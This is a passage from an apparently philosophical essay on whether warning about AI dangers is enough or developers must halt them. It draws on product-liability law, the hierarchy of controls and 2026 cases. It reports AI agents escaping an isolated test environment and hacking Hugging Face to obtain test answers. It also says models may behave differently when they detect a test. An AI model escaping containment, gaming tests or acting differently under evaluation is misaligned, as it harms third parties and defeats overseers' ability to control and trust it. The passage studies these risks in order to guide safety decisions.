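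People selling AI or opposing regulation would probably have said these things even if nobody had mentioned extinction. But some people who warn about AI have helped to spread the idea of a race. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out, Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI was close, might arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay that paired such warnings with a call for a trillion-dollar building programme. He then started an investment fund, which now manages more than $1.5 billion. Later in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

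As in 1939, the rival may not be in the same race. China's main plan for AI concentrates on using it throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. However, several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and the government's latest five-year plan proposes exploring ways to develop it. Even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race may help to start one. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the new American AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

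Alarm about a race has also slowed one of the competitors. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and some of the officials responsible had worked on catastrophic risks. If the restrictions delay Chinese companies, American ones have more room to be careful. But the restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips and to treat AI as a contest. It is not clear which effect is larger.

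### Does talk of extinction sell AI or distract from its harms?

Calo thinks most of the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were sincere, but doubts that concern about extinction was their only motive. Talking about a distant catastrophe costs a company far less than correcting biased systems or compensating people who lose their jobs. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised added that talk of doomsday encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation.

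In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument and find little support for it. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. They think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people worry. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI four months before the statement on extinction, which supports their explanation. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, which would be strange if fear increased sales.

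Their explanation seems right about 2023, but it leaves out how ChatGPT came to exist. If warnings helped persuade Musk and Altman to found OpenAI, they contributed indirectly to ChatGPT and the investment that followed it. Public statements may do little to attract money once a product is selling well, but they may have mattered a great deal when hardly anyone believed in the technology.

If warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, the people who suffer those harms are worse off, and that loss belongs in *k*. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether this happens in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the *New York Times*. Some participants read five items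 about threats to humanity's existence, others about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. A control group read nothing.

In the first experiment, items about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the distraction argument some support. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The difference disappeared when they repeated the measurement in a third, larger experiment. Throughout that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

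This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary readers forget about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, journalists and charities, who must divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulation. Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where in 2024 the governor signed several bills about deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

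Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe for the sake of other problems. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he replies that nobody normally tells climate campaigners to keep quiet to protect a discussion of child labour. The comparison is fair for public debate, where people can care about several problems at once, but less convincing for a safety team that must divide one budget among them.

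The readers in Hoes and Gilardi's study came to think AI slightly more capable of catastrophe. Warnings would need to have that kind of effect to speed up the race by advertising AI's power. But someone who thinks AI more capable of killing everyone may want tighter limits on it rather than to build or invest in it.

### Would the companies race anyway?

Companies have many reasons to hurry that are unrelated to extinction. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a model people could run on their own computers before a rival did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email, which Willison reproduces, came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Hassabis says that AI is arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, along with rivalry between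 countries (quoted in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

If profits would drive the race regardless, another warning can hardly speed it up. But the pressure to profit also makes restraint difficult. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Warnings have restrained scientists when competition was weaker. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers held off until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, in California, the following year. Hardly any industry existed to object, and many of the scientists depended on government grants.

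Some signs of restraint have also appeared in 2026. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed development over safety concerns, then resumed after adding safeguards. In June the American government forced Anthropic to take two of its most capable models offline. In September, after Anthropic researchers warned that AI might kill everyone, Senator Bernie Sanders called on other senators to meet about the danger. But any proposal to slow American companies still meets the objection that China might get ahead. As with the calls for a slowdown, events other than public warnings may explain much of this restraint.

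The effect of warnings on investment is also hard to isolate. Researchers could compare how shares in AI companies and chipmakers move in the hours after a prominent warning with how the rest of the market moves. But investors can take a warning as a sign both that the technology is powerful and that governments may restrict it, so a flat share price could mean that the two effects cancelled out.

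### A warning that might do either

Suppose a warning has a 10 per cent chance of leading to better safeguards, which would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a 5 per cent chance of speeding up the race, which would raise the risk by a quarter. The expected benefit is a 1 per cent reduction in the risk (0.10 × 0.10), and the expected harm is a 1.25 per cent increase (0.05 × 0.25). The warning therefore does more harm than good in expectation, and *e* is −0.0025.

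If the warning has only a 3 per cent chance of speeding up the race, the expected increase falls to 0.75 per cent and the warning does more good than harm. The table gives these results as numbers of lives, assuming a 5 per cent risk of extinction and a population of 8 billion.

| Chance that the warning speeds up the race | Efficacy (*e*) | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +0.0025 | Saves 1 million lives |
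| 4% | 0 | None |
| 5% | −0.0025 | Costs 1 million lives |

Nobody can estimate the chance of backfire precisely enough to tell 3 per cent from 5 per cent. The break-even figure, above which the warning does net harm, is also uncertain because it depends on the other guesses. It is 2 per cent if the warning has a 5 per cent chance of leading to better safeguards, and 6 per cent if that chance is 15 per cent.

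We cannot assume that the unpredictable effects of warnings about AI cancel out, because there are specific reasons to expect both help and harm. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that this assumption is reasonable only when we have no particular reason to expect one effect rather than its opposite. For example, a phone call might delay a driver and so cause a crash, but it might just as easily prevent one.

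A potential warner still has to choose, and silence also has uncertain effects. If her best estimate is that warning and silence would lead to about the same expected number of deaths, the aim of saving lives gives her little reason to prefer either. Other considerations can then decide the matter, such as people's interest in knowing about a danger that others are imposing on them. These considerations can make a warning permissible and perhaps admirable, but they do not create a duty of *rescue*.

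The balance has probably shifted in favor of public warnings since 2015. Investors no longer need persuading that AI matters, so a warning does little to make the technology seem more powerful. New evidence of danger can still change what regulators do. The largest remaining risk is probably that a warning will alarm a government, because governments could still spend far more on AI, and develop it more secretly, than they have so far.

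An AI company should be especially suspicious of the conclusion that silence is safer, because silence also serves its interests. A company that is still training more powerful systems is already speeding up the race far more than it would by reporting its test results honestly.

### Does a warner answer for other people's reactions?

Suppose an auditor discovers that a bank is short of money. If she tells the newspapers, depositors will rush to take out their savings, and a bank that might have survived will collapse. Each depositor acts reasonably, since those who arrive last may get nothing. If she tells the regulator instead, it can lend the bank money or close it in an orderly way.

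AI companies in a race are like the depositors. Each may have good reason to hurry if the others do, even though all would be safer if they slowed down. The auditor would not be to blame for the collapse in the way a thief who emptied the vault would be. But she made a bad choice if she could foresee the run and could have called the regulator instead.

The same holds for someone who warns about AI. When we work out *e*, we count foreseeable reactions no matter who is responsible for them, because the people in danger die either way. But as Woollard's account suggests, a person who tells the truth and asks for restraint does not *do* the harm when others freely decide to race, and most of the blame belongs to the people who race. Altman may be right that Yudkowsky influenced him, but Altman decided to start the company. People who warn of a danger and then build the dangerous thing themselves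 cannot blame the result on other people's reactions.

A warner can do a good deal to make a bad reaction less likely. Saying "Nobody knows how to control this, including whoever builds it first" gives people much less reason to race than saying "Whoever builds this first will rule the world", and is closer to what most people who fear losing control of AI believe. Asking for limits that would also bind competitors helps too, as the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did when they called for an international effort. Warners should share details that would help someone build the system only with people who need them to make it safer.

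People who issue warnings could also test their wording in advance using Hoes and Gilardi's method, with questions about whether readers want faster development or stricter limits. In the worked example, wording that lowered the chance of backfire from 5 to 3 per cent would save an expected 2 million lives.

Choosing whom to warn is harder than it looks in the bank example. A bank's regulator wants to prevent a run, but Einstein wrote privately to a president who had good reason to want a bomb. A confidential warning to one government may be more dangerous than a public one, because that government can start building before anyone else can object. What the recipients want and can do matters most.

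Many warnings give nobody a reason to build AI faster, so fear of a race does not excuse withholding them. One example is an engineer's report to a safety regulator that a system sometimes disables its monitoring software.

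## When the danger must be stopped and not only announced

An engineer who tells a safety regulator that an AI system sometimes disables its monitoring software may have done everything she can. Her employer could publish the same report, but it can also switch the system off. If the employer issues a warning and leaves the system running, everyone else has to protect themselves from the system.

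We judge dog owners similarly. A neighbour who sees a dangerous dog loose in the street does enough by shouting to the people nearby. The owner must also catch the dog, even if she puts up a sign. She can do more than the neighbour to prevent a bite, and if she leaves the dog loose and it bites someone, she lets herself do harm rather than merely allowing harm. A sign would also shift the burden to people who did nothing to create the danger but would have to walk another way to work.

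But sometimes we expect only a warning, even from the person who controls the danger. A farmer may keep a bull in a field and hang a notice on the gate. Safety engineers and courts have had to work out when a warning is enough.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank the ways of protecting workers in a *hierarchy of controls*. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the American government's research institute for workplace safety, gives five levels, starting with the most effective. For a factory with a dangerously noisy machine, they might be:

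1. *Elimination*: stop using the noisy process.
2. *Substitution*: buy a quieter machine.
3. *Engineering controls*: build an enclosure around the machine.
4. *Administrative controls*: shorten shifts near the machine and put up warning signs.
5. *Personal protective equipment*: hand out earplugs.

OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet from the agency that enforces American workplace safety law, places warnings at the fourth level, along with training and inspections. The first three levels rank higher because they require little effort from the people at risk. An enclosure protects a worker who is tired, new to the job or unable to read, while a sign works only if people notice and obey it. In our terms, removing a hazard usually has a higher *e* than warning about it.

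The ranking does not require employers to eliminate every hazard regardless of cost. OSHA tells them to consider whether a control is readily available, cost-effective and appropriate to the likelihood of injury. A substitute may also bring new dangers. NIOSH accepts protective equipment while an employer is developing a better control, or when no better control would work. It seems reasonable to treat warnings the same way. A company that discovers a fault on Monday and can repair it by Friday should warn people on Monday, but it must still make the repair.

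NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution are often the hardest controls to introduce into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest while people are still designing it. A company that looks for hazards late will therefore often be able to afford only a warning, and it may be to blame for having no other option.

For a frontier AI company, elimination would mean not training a dangerous model, and substitution would mean training a less capable one. Testing a model on computers with no internet connection is an engineering control. Even an alarming published report about the model's dangers is only an administrative control.

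### A tyre with a clear label

American courts also prefer a safer product to a warning. The facts of the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) show why. Roberto Martinez was at work, fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, when the tyre exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre warned never to do this and showed an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. But Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he thought the rim was 16 inches too. He also broke the label's instructions by leaning over the tyre and not using a mounting machine, though his employer had not given him a working one.

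The manufacturer, Goodrich, argued that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the label. But by the early 1980s several competitors had adopted a stronger bead, the wire hoop that holds a tyre to its rim. Goodrich began using the stronger bead in some of its own tyres in 1991, a year after making this one. The jury found the tyre defective, and the court upheld that finding.

The judges relied on section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which updates the older *Restatement*'s rules on dangerous products. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out must do so, rather than give a warning that leaves "a significant residuum of such risks". In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a worker slips from the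 back step of a moving rubbish truck and loses a foot in the compactor. There was a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but he could not follow it as he fell.

The dissenting judges pointed out that the label was clear and that few people had reported accidents with tyres that carried it. The majority agreed that a jury should consider such evidence, but would not let a good label decide the case by itself. That seems right, since a label that prevents most accidents may still leave some that a better tyre would have prevented.

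However, as Ausness explains in *Danger Is My Business*, the law generally requires manufacturers to spend money on safety only until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. Courts sometimes accept even less, letting companies sell cigarettes and alcohol if they warn of risks that are not common knowledge, and sell some safety equipment as an optional extra. Ausness defends some of this leniency on the grounds that people may choose to take risks, and that extra safety features can make a product too expensive for poorer customers. These are good reasons when the buyer is the person in danger, but they do little to justify letting a haulage firm save money by buying lorries with weak brakes, which endanger other people on the road.

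### Warnings and recalls

Different rules apply once customers have the product. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) describes section 10 of the *Restatement*, which requires a seller to warn customers after a sale if four conditions hold. First, the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk. Second, it can identify the people who need a warning, and they probably don't know about the risk. Third, it can reach them, and they can act on the warning. Fourth, the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. This is close to asking whether p × e × N is greater than that burden.

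A duty to warn can exist even when *p* is low. One type of Goodyear wheel rim had gone through millions of tyre changes with only about 134 explosions, many of them due to misuse. But the explosions usually killed or seriously injured someone, and Goodyear kept selling tyres for the rims after it stopped making the rims themselves. In 1988 Minnesota's supreme court held that the company had a continuing duty to warn.

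Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or regulator specifically requires the recall or the seller begins one voluntarily, and then only if it handles the recall unreasonably. Bexis (2024), writing for lawyers who defend manufacturers, notes that Illinois recognises no general duty to recall a product and no duty to warn about it after the sale.

A manufacturer may still have a *moral* duty to do more than warn. As Steenson explains, the *Restatement* limits recalls because requiring one for every safety improvement would burden sellers excessively, and because government agencies can better judge when a recall is necessary. The first reason does not apply to a product that will kill people, and the second holds only if a suitable agency exists.

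For AI, neither reason is very strong. In April 2026 a student argued in The Progressive that companies in California must report AI catastrophes, but that no government body has the power to do anything about them. The American government did force Anthropic to take two models offline in June, but no agency routinely recalls AI systems the way one recalls cars. A recall may also be much less burdensome for an AI company than for Goodyear, which would have had to find hundreds of thousands of rims. A company that runs a system on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once. If it lets people download the system, it can't recall it, so it has to be much surer before release that the system is safe.

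### When is a warning enough?

These practices suggest three conditions under which someone who controls a hazard can discharge their duty by warning:

1. The people they warn can avoid the harm.
2. The risk that remains is acceptable.
3. Removing the hazard would cost far more than the further harm it would prevent.

The farmer meets all three. Walkers can go round the field, those who read the notice are in little danger, and the farmer could remove the hazard only by giving up the bull. Goodrich clearly failed the third, because a better bead was already available. It probably failed the other two as well, because a worker could easily mistake a rim's size, as Martinez did, and might not have the equipment the label told him to use.

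The third condition requires comparing removal with a warning, and not with doing nothing. If *e*<sub>w</sub> is the share of the harm that a warning would avert, and *e*<sub>r</sub> is the share that removing the hazard would avert, the further harm averted by removal is

p × (e<sub>r</sub> − e<sub>w</sub>) × N.

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100,000 boilers with a fault that will certainly kill ten people if nothing is done. A notice would cost $1 million and save six of them. Sending engineers to repair the boilers would cost $20 million and save nine. Repairs would therefore save another 1 × (0.9 − 0.6) × 10 = 3 lives for another $19 million, which is equivalent to 1.9 lives at the exchange rate we used for the medicine system, so the manufacturer should make them. If it compared the notice only with silence, it might stop there, because saving six lives for $1 million looks like excellent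 value.

If the only remedy were to replace every boiler, at a total cost of $100 million, the extra cost would be equivalent to 9.9 lives. A consequentialist would accept the notice in that case, and in any case where the extra cost exceeded the equivalent of three lives. The condition includes the words "far more" because the manufacturer's own boilers would kill those three people, and anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will expect the manufacturer to bear a larger burden to save them. We can't say precisely how much larger.

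The conditions do not all matter equally. The first two matter most when the people in danger did not choose the risk. If everyone in danger has chosen the risk and understands it, as with climbers who buy a lightweight rope, a warning may be enough even when a stronger rope would not cost much more.

### People who never used the system

Compare our system that advises patients on medicine with one that could escape from its developer's control and attack computers anywhere.

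| Condition | Medicine system | System that could escape |
|---|---|---|
| The people warned can avoid the harm | Mostly: patients can check doses with a pharmacist | Hardly: a person who never used it can still lose power, savings or medical care |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Perhaps: patients choose the risk and get the benefit | Doubtful: most of those at risk have not chosen it, and some gain nothing |
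| Removal would cost far more | Depends on how many patients it helps | Only if the chance of disaster is very small |

The third condition is the one the company is most likely to meet, because a powerful AI system may do a great deal of good. Suppose withdrawing one for a year would delay medical research and lead to 10,000 deaths. If the system has a 1 in 1 million chance of killing all 8 billion people that year, withdrawing it would prevent 8,000 deaths in expectation. Withdrawal would then cause more deaths than it prevents, though not *far* more. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, withdrawal would prevent 8 million deaths in expectation, and the company could not argue that it meets the condition.

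Product liability also leaves a gap that the hierarchy of controls does not. In Texas, a plaintiff who claims that a design is defective must show that a safer alternative existed. A frontier AI company could argue that its design is not defective because nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable system that is safer. That defence is fair for a maker of kitchen knives but strange for the developer of a system that endangers people who never wanted it, because the developer could also choose not to build it.

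### The driver who announces the jump

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company with a taxi driver. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström then considers Sam Altman deciding in August 2025 whether OpenAI should release GPT-5.

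Häggström thinks three differences make Altman's obligation to hold back stronger than the driver's. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from an AI model, the stakes are vastly higher, and Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people he may endanger, while the driver at least asks his passengers.

The first two are less clear. An unknown probability might be much lower than 1 per cent, and GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes in a taxi. Häggström answers the first point by arguing that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their tests can show this, because no one can test every situation and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that month caused no catastrophe, but that does not show that the risk was reasonable.

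The third difference matters most here. Suppose the driver announces, without asking his passengers, that he is going to jump and that they may all die. They now know everything he knows, and they can't get out. No one would say he had done his duty by warning them. Yet the heads of the largest AI companies are in a similar position when they sign statements about extinction and keep building.

Consent could make a difference, but it is hard to say whose is needed. Häggström accepts that if every person on Earth had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project. He argues that AI companies instead need democratic consent, from elections in which voters understand the risks and AI is a central issue. Few technologies have ever met such a demanding standard, but it may be justified for AI because some of its makers have said, as few makers of other technologies have, that it might kill everyone.

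Häggström also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that continued AI development causes extinction. If companies applied that limit to each new model, and every model reached it, extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases, assuming the risks were independent. A company that finds the remaining risk acceptable must therefore also count the risk from the models it and its rivals intend to release next.

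### Would a rival build it anyway?

AI companies have a serious answer to the taxi comparison. The driver can wait for the bridge to close, but if one AI company stops, its rivals will go on and may be less careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that many organisations can now build powerful AI, so the danger depends heavily on *how* they build it. He also thinks a careful company near the front can improve the others. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

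Amodei claims that his company makes the harm less likely, which is a better defence than the excuse that someone else would have done the same harm anyway. A sober driver who takes the wheel from a drunk one may be helping the passengers even if he can't stop the taxi.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) puts the argument in numbers. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic wins the race, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. If we add that Anthropic has a 1 in 3 chance of winning, the overall chance is about 67 per cent if it competes and 60 per cent if it drops out. If the bad outcome kills everyone, competing saves more than 500 million lives in expectation.

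But one more competitor may make all the others hurry. If that lowered every company's chance of success by 7 percentage points, the whole benefit would disappear. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and nobody has measured by how much.

The argument also works only for a company that is more careful than its rivals. Häggström recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began partly because their founders distrusted a company already in the race. The founders cannot all have been right that the technology was safer in their own hands. Häggström adds that rivals' behaviour may explain what a company does without excusing it. If every company justifies its conduct by the others' recklessness, they all reach an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

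A company should also try to stop the race before joining it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The group would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Häggström thinks people who bring up China forget that its leaders are no keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is surely true, but leaders who think the risk is small may still race, so negotiators would have to persuade them that it isn't.

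Even if the rival argument succeeds, it gives companies no reason to keep quiet about a hazard or to avoid a short halt that would not change who wins. It also fails if nobody can make the system safe, because a careful company would then be no better than a reckless one. Amodei seems to accept this, since he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. A company that would lose its whole business by reaching that conclusion should let outsiders help judge the evidence.

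### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic has made one short halt. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company had decided to require stronger security and alignment than it then had. It wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, and to bring the model's behaviour closer to what its developers intended. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

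The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. If Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about two months.

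Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. If a train stops for an hour for brake repairs and then makes up the time, its passengers arrive no later but are much safer. Two to three days is a fair measure of the extra time the delay gives governments and other researchers to prepare, but it doesn't measure whether Anthropic's security will be better in January, which was the delay's main purpose.

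Outsiders can't easily check that either. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei says the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees, and these evaluators might be able to answer the question.

### Keeping a model away from the public

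A company can also restrict a dangerous system without abandoning it. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

The restricted release did much more than a warning could have done, because it gave some defenders a head start. If Anthropic had instead released the model with a notice that criminals might use it to break into hospitals, the hospitals would have had to defend themselves at once. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.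 If competitors kept to the trend, defenders had roughly seven months before others caught up. But Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public after only two months, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

In the hierarchy of controls, restricting access is only an administrative control, because the hazard still exists and people have to keep others away from it. Restricting access can reduce misuse by outsiders, but it does little about a system that causes harm while its own developers are testing it.

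### The break-in of July 2026

That is what happened at OpenAI three months later. On 21 July the company announced that AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

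California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit seems to single OpenAI out (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson added that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

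OpenAI had some chance to act earlier. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that for weeks the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of them, according to *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (International Business Times, 2026).

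If OpenAI had recognised those signs and decided to warn people, it would not have known whom to warn, since nothing suggests that it could have predicted which company its agents would attack. It could have told every company with a website to be careful, but the agents used stolen credentials and a weakness that Hugging Face could not have repaired because nobody knew about it. A general warning might have led Hugging Face to watch its servers more closely, so *e* would have been slightly above zero.

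Publishing all the incidents, about 80 if Bonta's figure is right, could have helped other AI companies check their own test environments and shown legislators that the problem kept recurring. But such reports protect people mainly by leading someone to stop or contain the tests, which OpenAI could have done itself.

Halting would have required much less. OpenAI could have suspended the tests that showed agents getting out, and resumed them once it had cut off every route to the internet. After the attack, it built more isolated test environments, tightened internet restrictions and added monitoring. These are mostly engineering controls, and introducing them in June would probably have meant losing a few weeks of testing. Hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was, but a company does not need to foresee a particular attack to know that agents should not be able to get out of an isolated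 test environment.

The warning therefore fails all three conditions. Hugging Face could not have avoided the harm by heeding it, nobody outside OpenAI had accepted the risk, and containing the agents would have been a fairly small burden. Part of Bonta's case follows the same logic. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a legal wrong that endangers a whole community, and asks the court to order OpenAI to end it. If the court agreed, it would not let OpenAI continue as before just because it published more reports.

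### What people who cannot halt a system may do

Most employees and nearly all outsiders cannot switch a system off. After warning those who can, they may still be able to do something.

An employee can refuse to take part in dangerous work, such as running a test she thinks will escape its environment. Her refusal matters most when the company needs her in particular. The night before *Challenger* launched, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to fly. Another manager signed instead, so the launch went ahead. But someone else had to take responsibility for the recommendation, and McDonald did not vouch for something he thought was unsafe.

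She can also resign. That ends her own contribution, and a prominent resignation can draw attention to a warning. But she also loses her access to the test results and her vote in meetings, and her replacement may care less about safety. This is the rival argument on a small scale, and for one person it is sometimes a good one. A safety researcher should probably stay if she regularly gets dangerous tests postponed, and leave if her managers ignore her but use her name in press releases.

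An employee can only recommend that a company stop a danger, but regulators and courts can order it to. Some employees in California have legal protection if they report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, and the suit against OpenAI shows that the office is prepared to act. Outsiders can give regulators evidence, sue if a system has injured them, and campaign for laws that would let the government shut down a dangerous system quickly. The student writing in The Progressive suggests asking representatives, "What is your plan for an AI catastrophe?"

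None of this permits people to harm others in order to stop a system, even if they believe that an AI company may kill everyone. Burning down a data centre, for example, could kill a night guard and destroy computers that hospitals might depend on. It would also probably fail, because the company could run a copy of the system elsewhere, and governments might stop listening to everyone who had given the same warning peacefully. The stakes-sensitivity principle requires a great deal of people when the stakes are high, but it does not require acts that a serious moral constraint forbids.

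An employee whose job includes the authority to stop a test is in a much better position. If she sees agents leaving their test environment, she should shut them down before writing the report.

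## Three cases taken through the whole assessment

Most decisions about warnings are harder than the decision to stop a runaway test because they depend on several questions at once. Two real cases from 2026 and one invented case show how the answers combine. Some answers are facts, some are estimates and some are moral judgments, and people who disagree about a warning should know which kind they disagree about.

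### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the weak algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's *post-quantum* standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

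The government had already told the public part of this. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes, issued a statement with two other agencies. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Everything described so far is documented.

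Classifying the companies' earlier public silence requires a moral judgment. They did not create the weaknesses, which were already there, so they mostly resemble the engineer who notices a crack in a stranger's bridge. But they built the models that found the weaknesses, and a thief who stole the models or the findings could use them to attack people. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials fear China could do this. For that danger, the companies are more like the builder, and they owe the public good security as well as a warning.

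The companies' warning to the government has led to restrictions on their own research. According to VandeHei, the government asked them to pause work on breaking encryption. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work. Large companies can easily bear these restrictions, but another laboratory that expects to lose a line of research if it reports a hazard has a reason not to look for hazards.

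Owners of bitcoin, a digital currency that relies on cryptographic signatures to authorise payments, have borne larger costs. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that the price fell by almost 14 per cent on 3 December before recovering slightly. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that by early on 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November. The government's warning cannot explain the whole fall. Figures in Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) imply that the price was already down to about $59,000 before 3 December, so roughly half of the fall came earlier. Stocks were flat on 3 December, which suggests that investors saw a danger to bitcoin in particular.

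Only some of the loss was a cost of warning. If bitcoin's signatures are weak, its old price was too high, and people who bought after the warning avoided overpaying. *k* should include only the losses of people who sold because they misunderstood the danger, and nobody knows how large those losses were.

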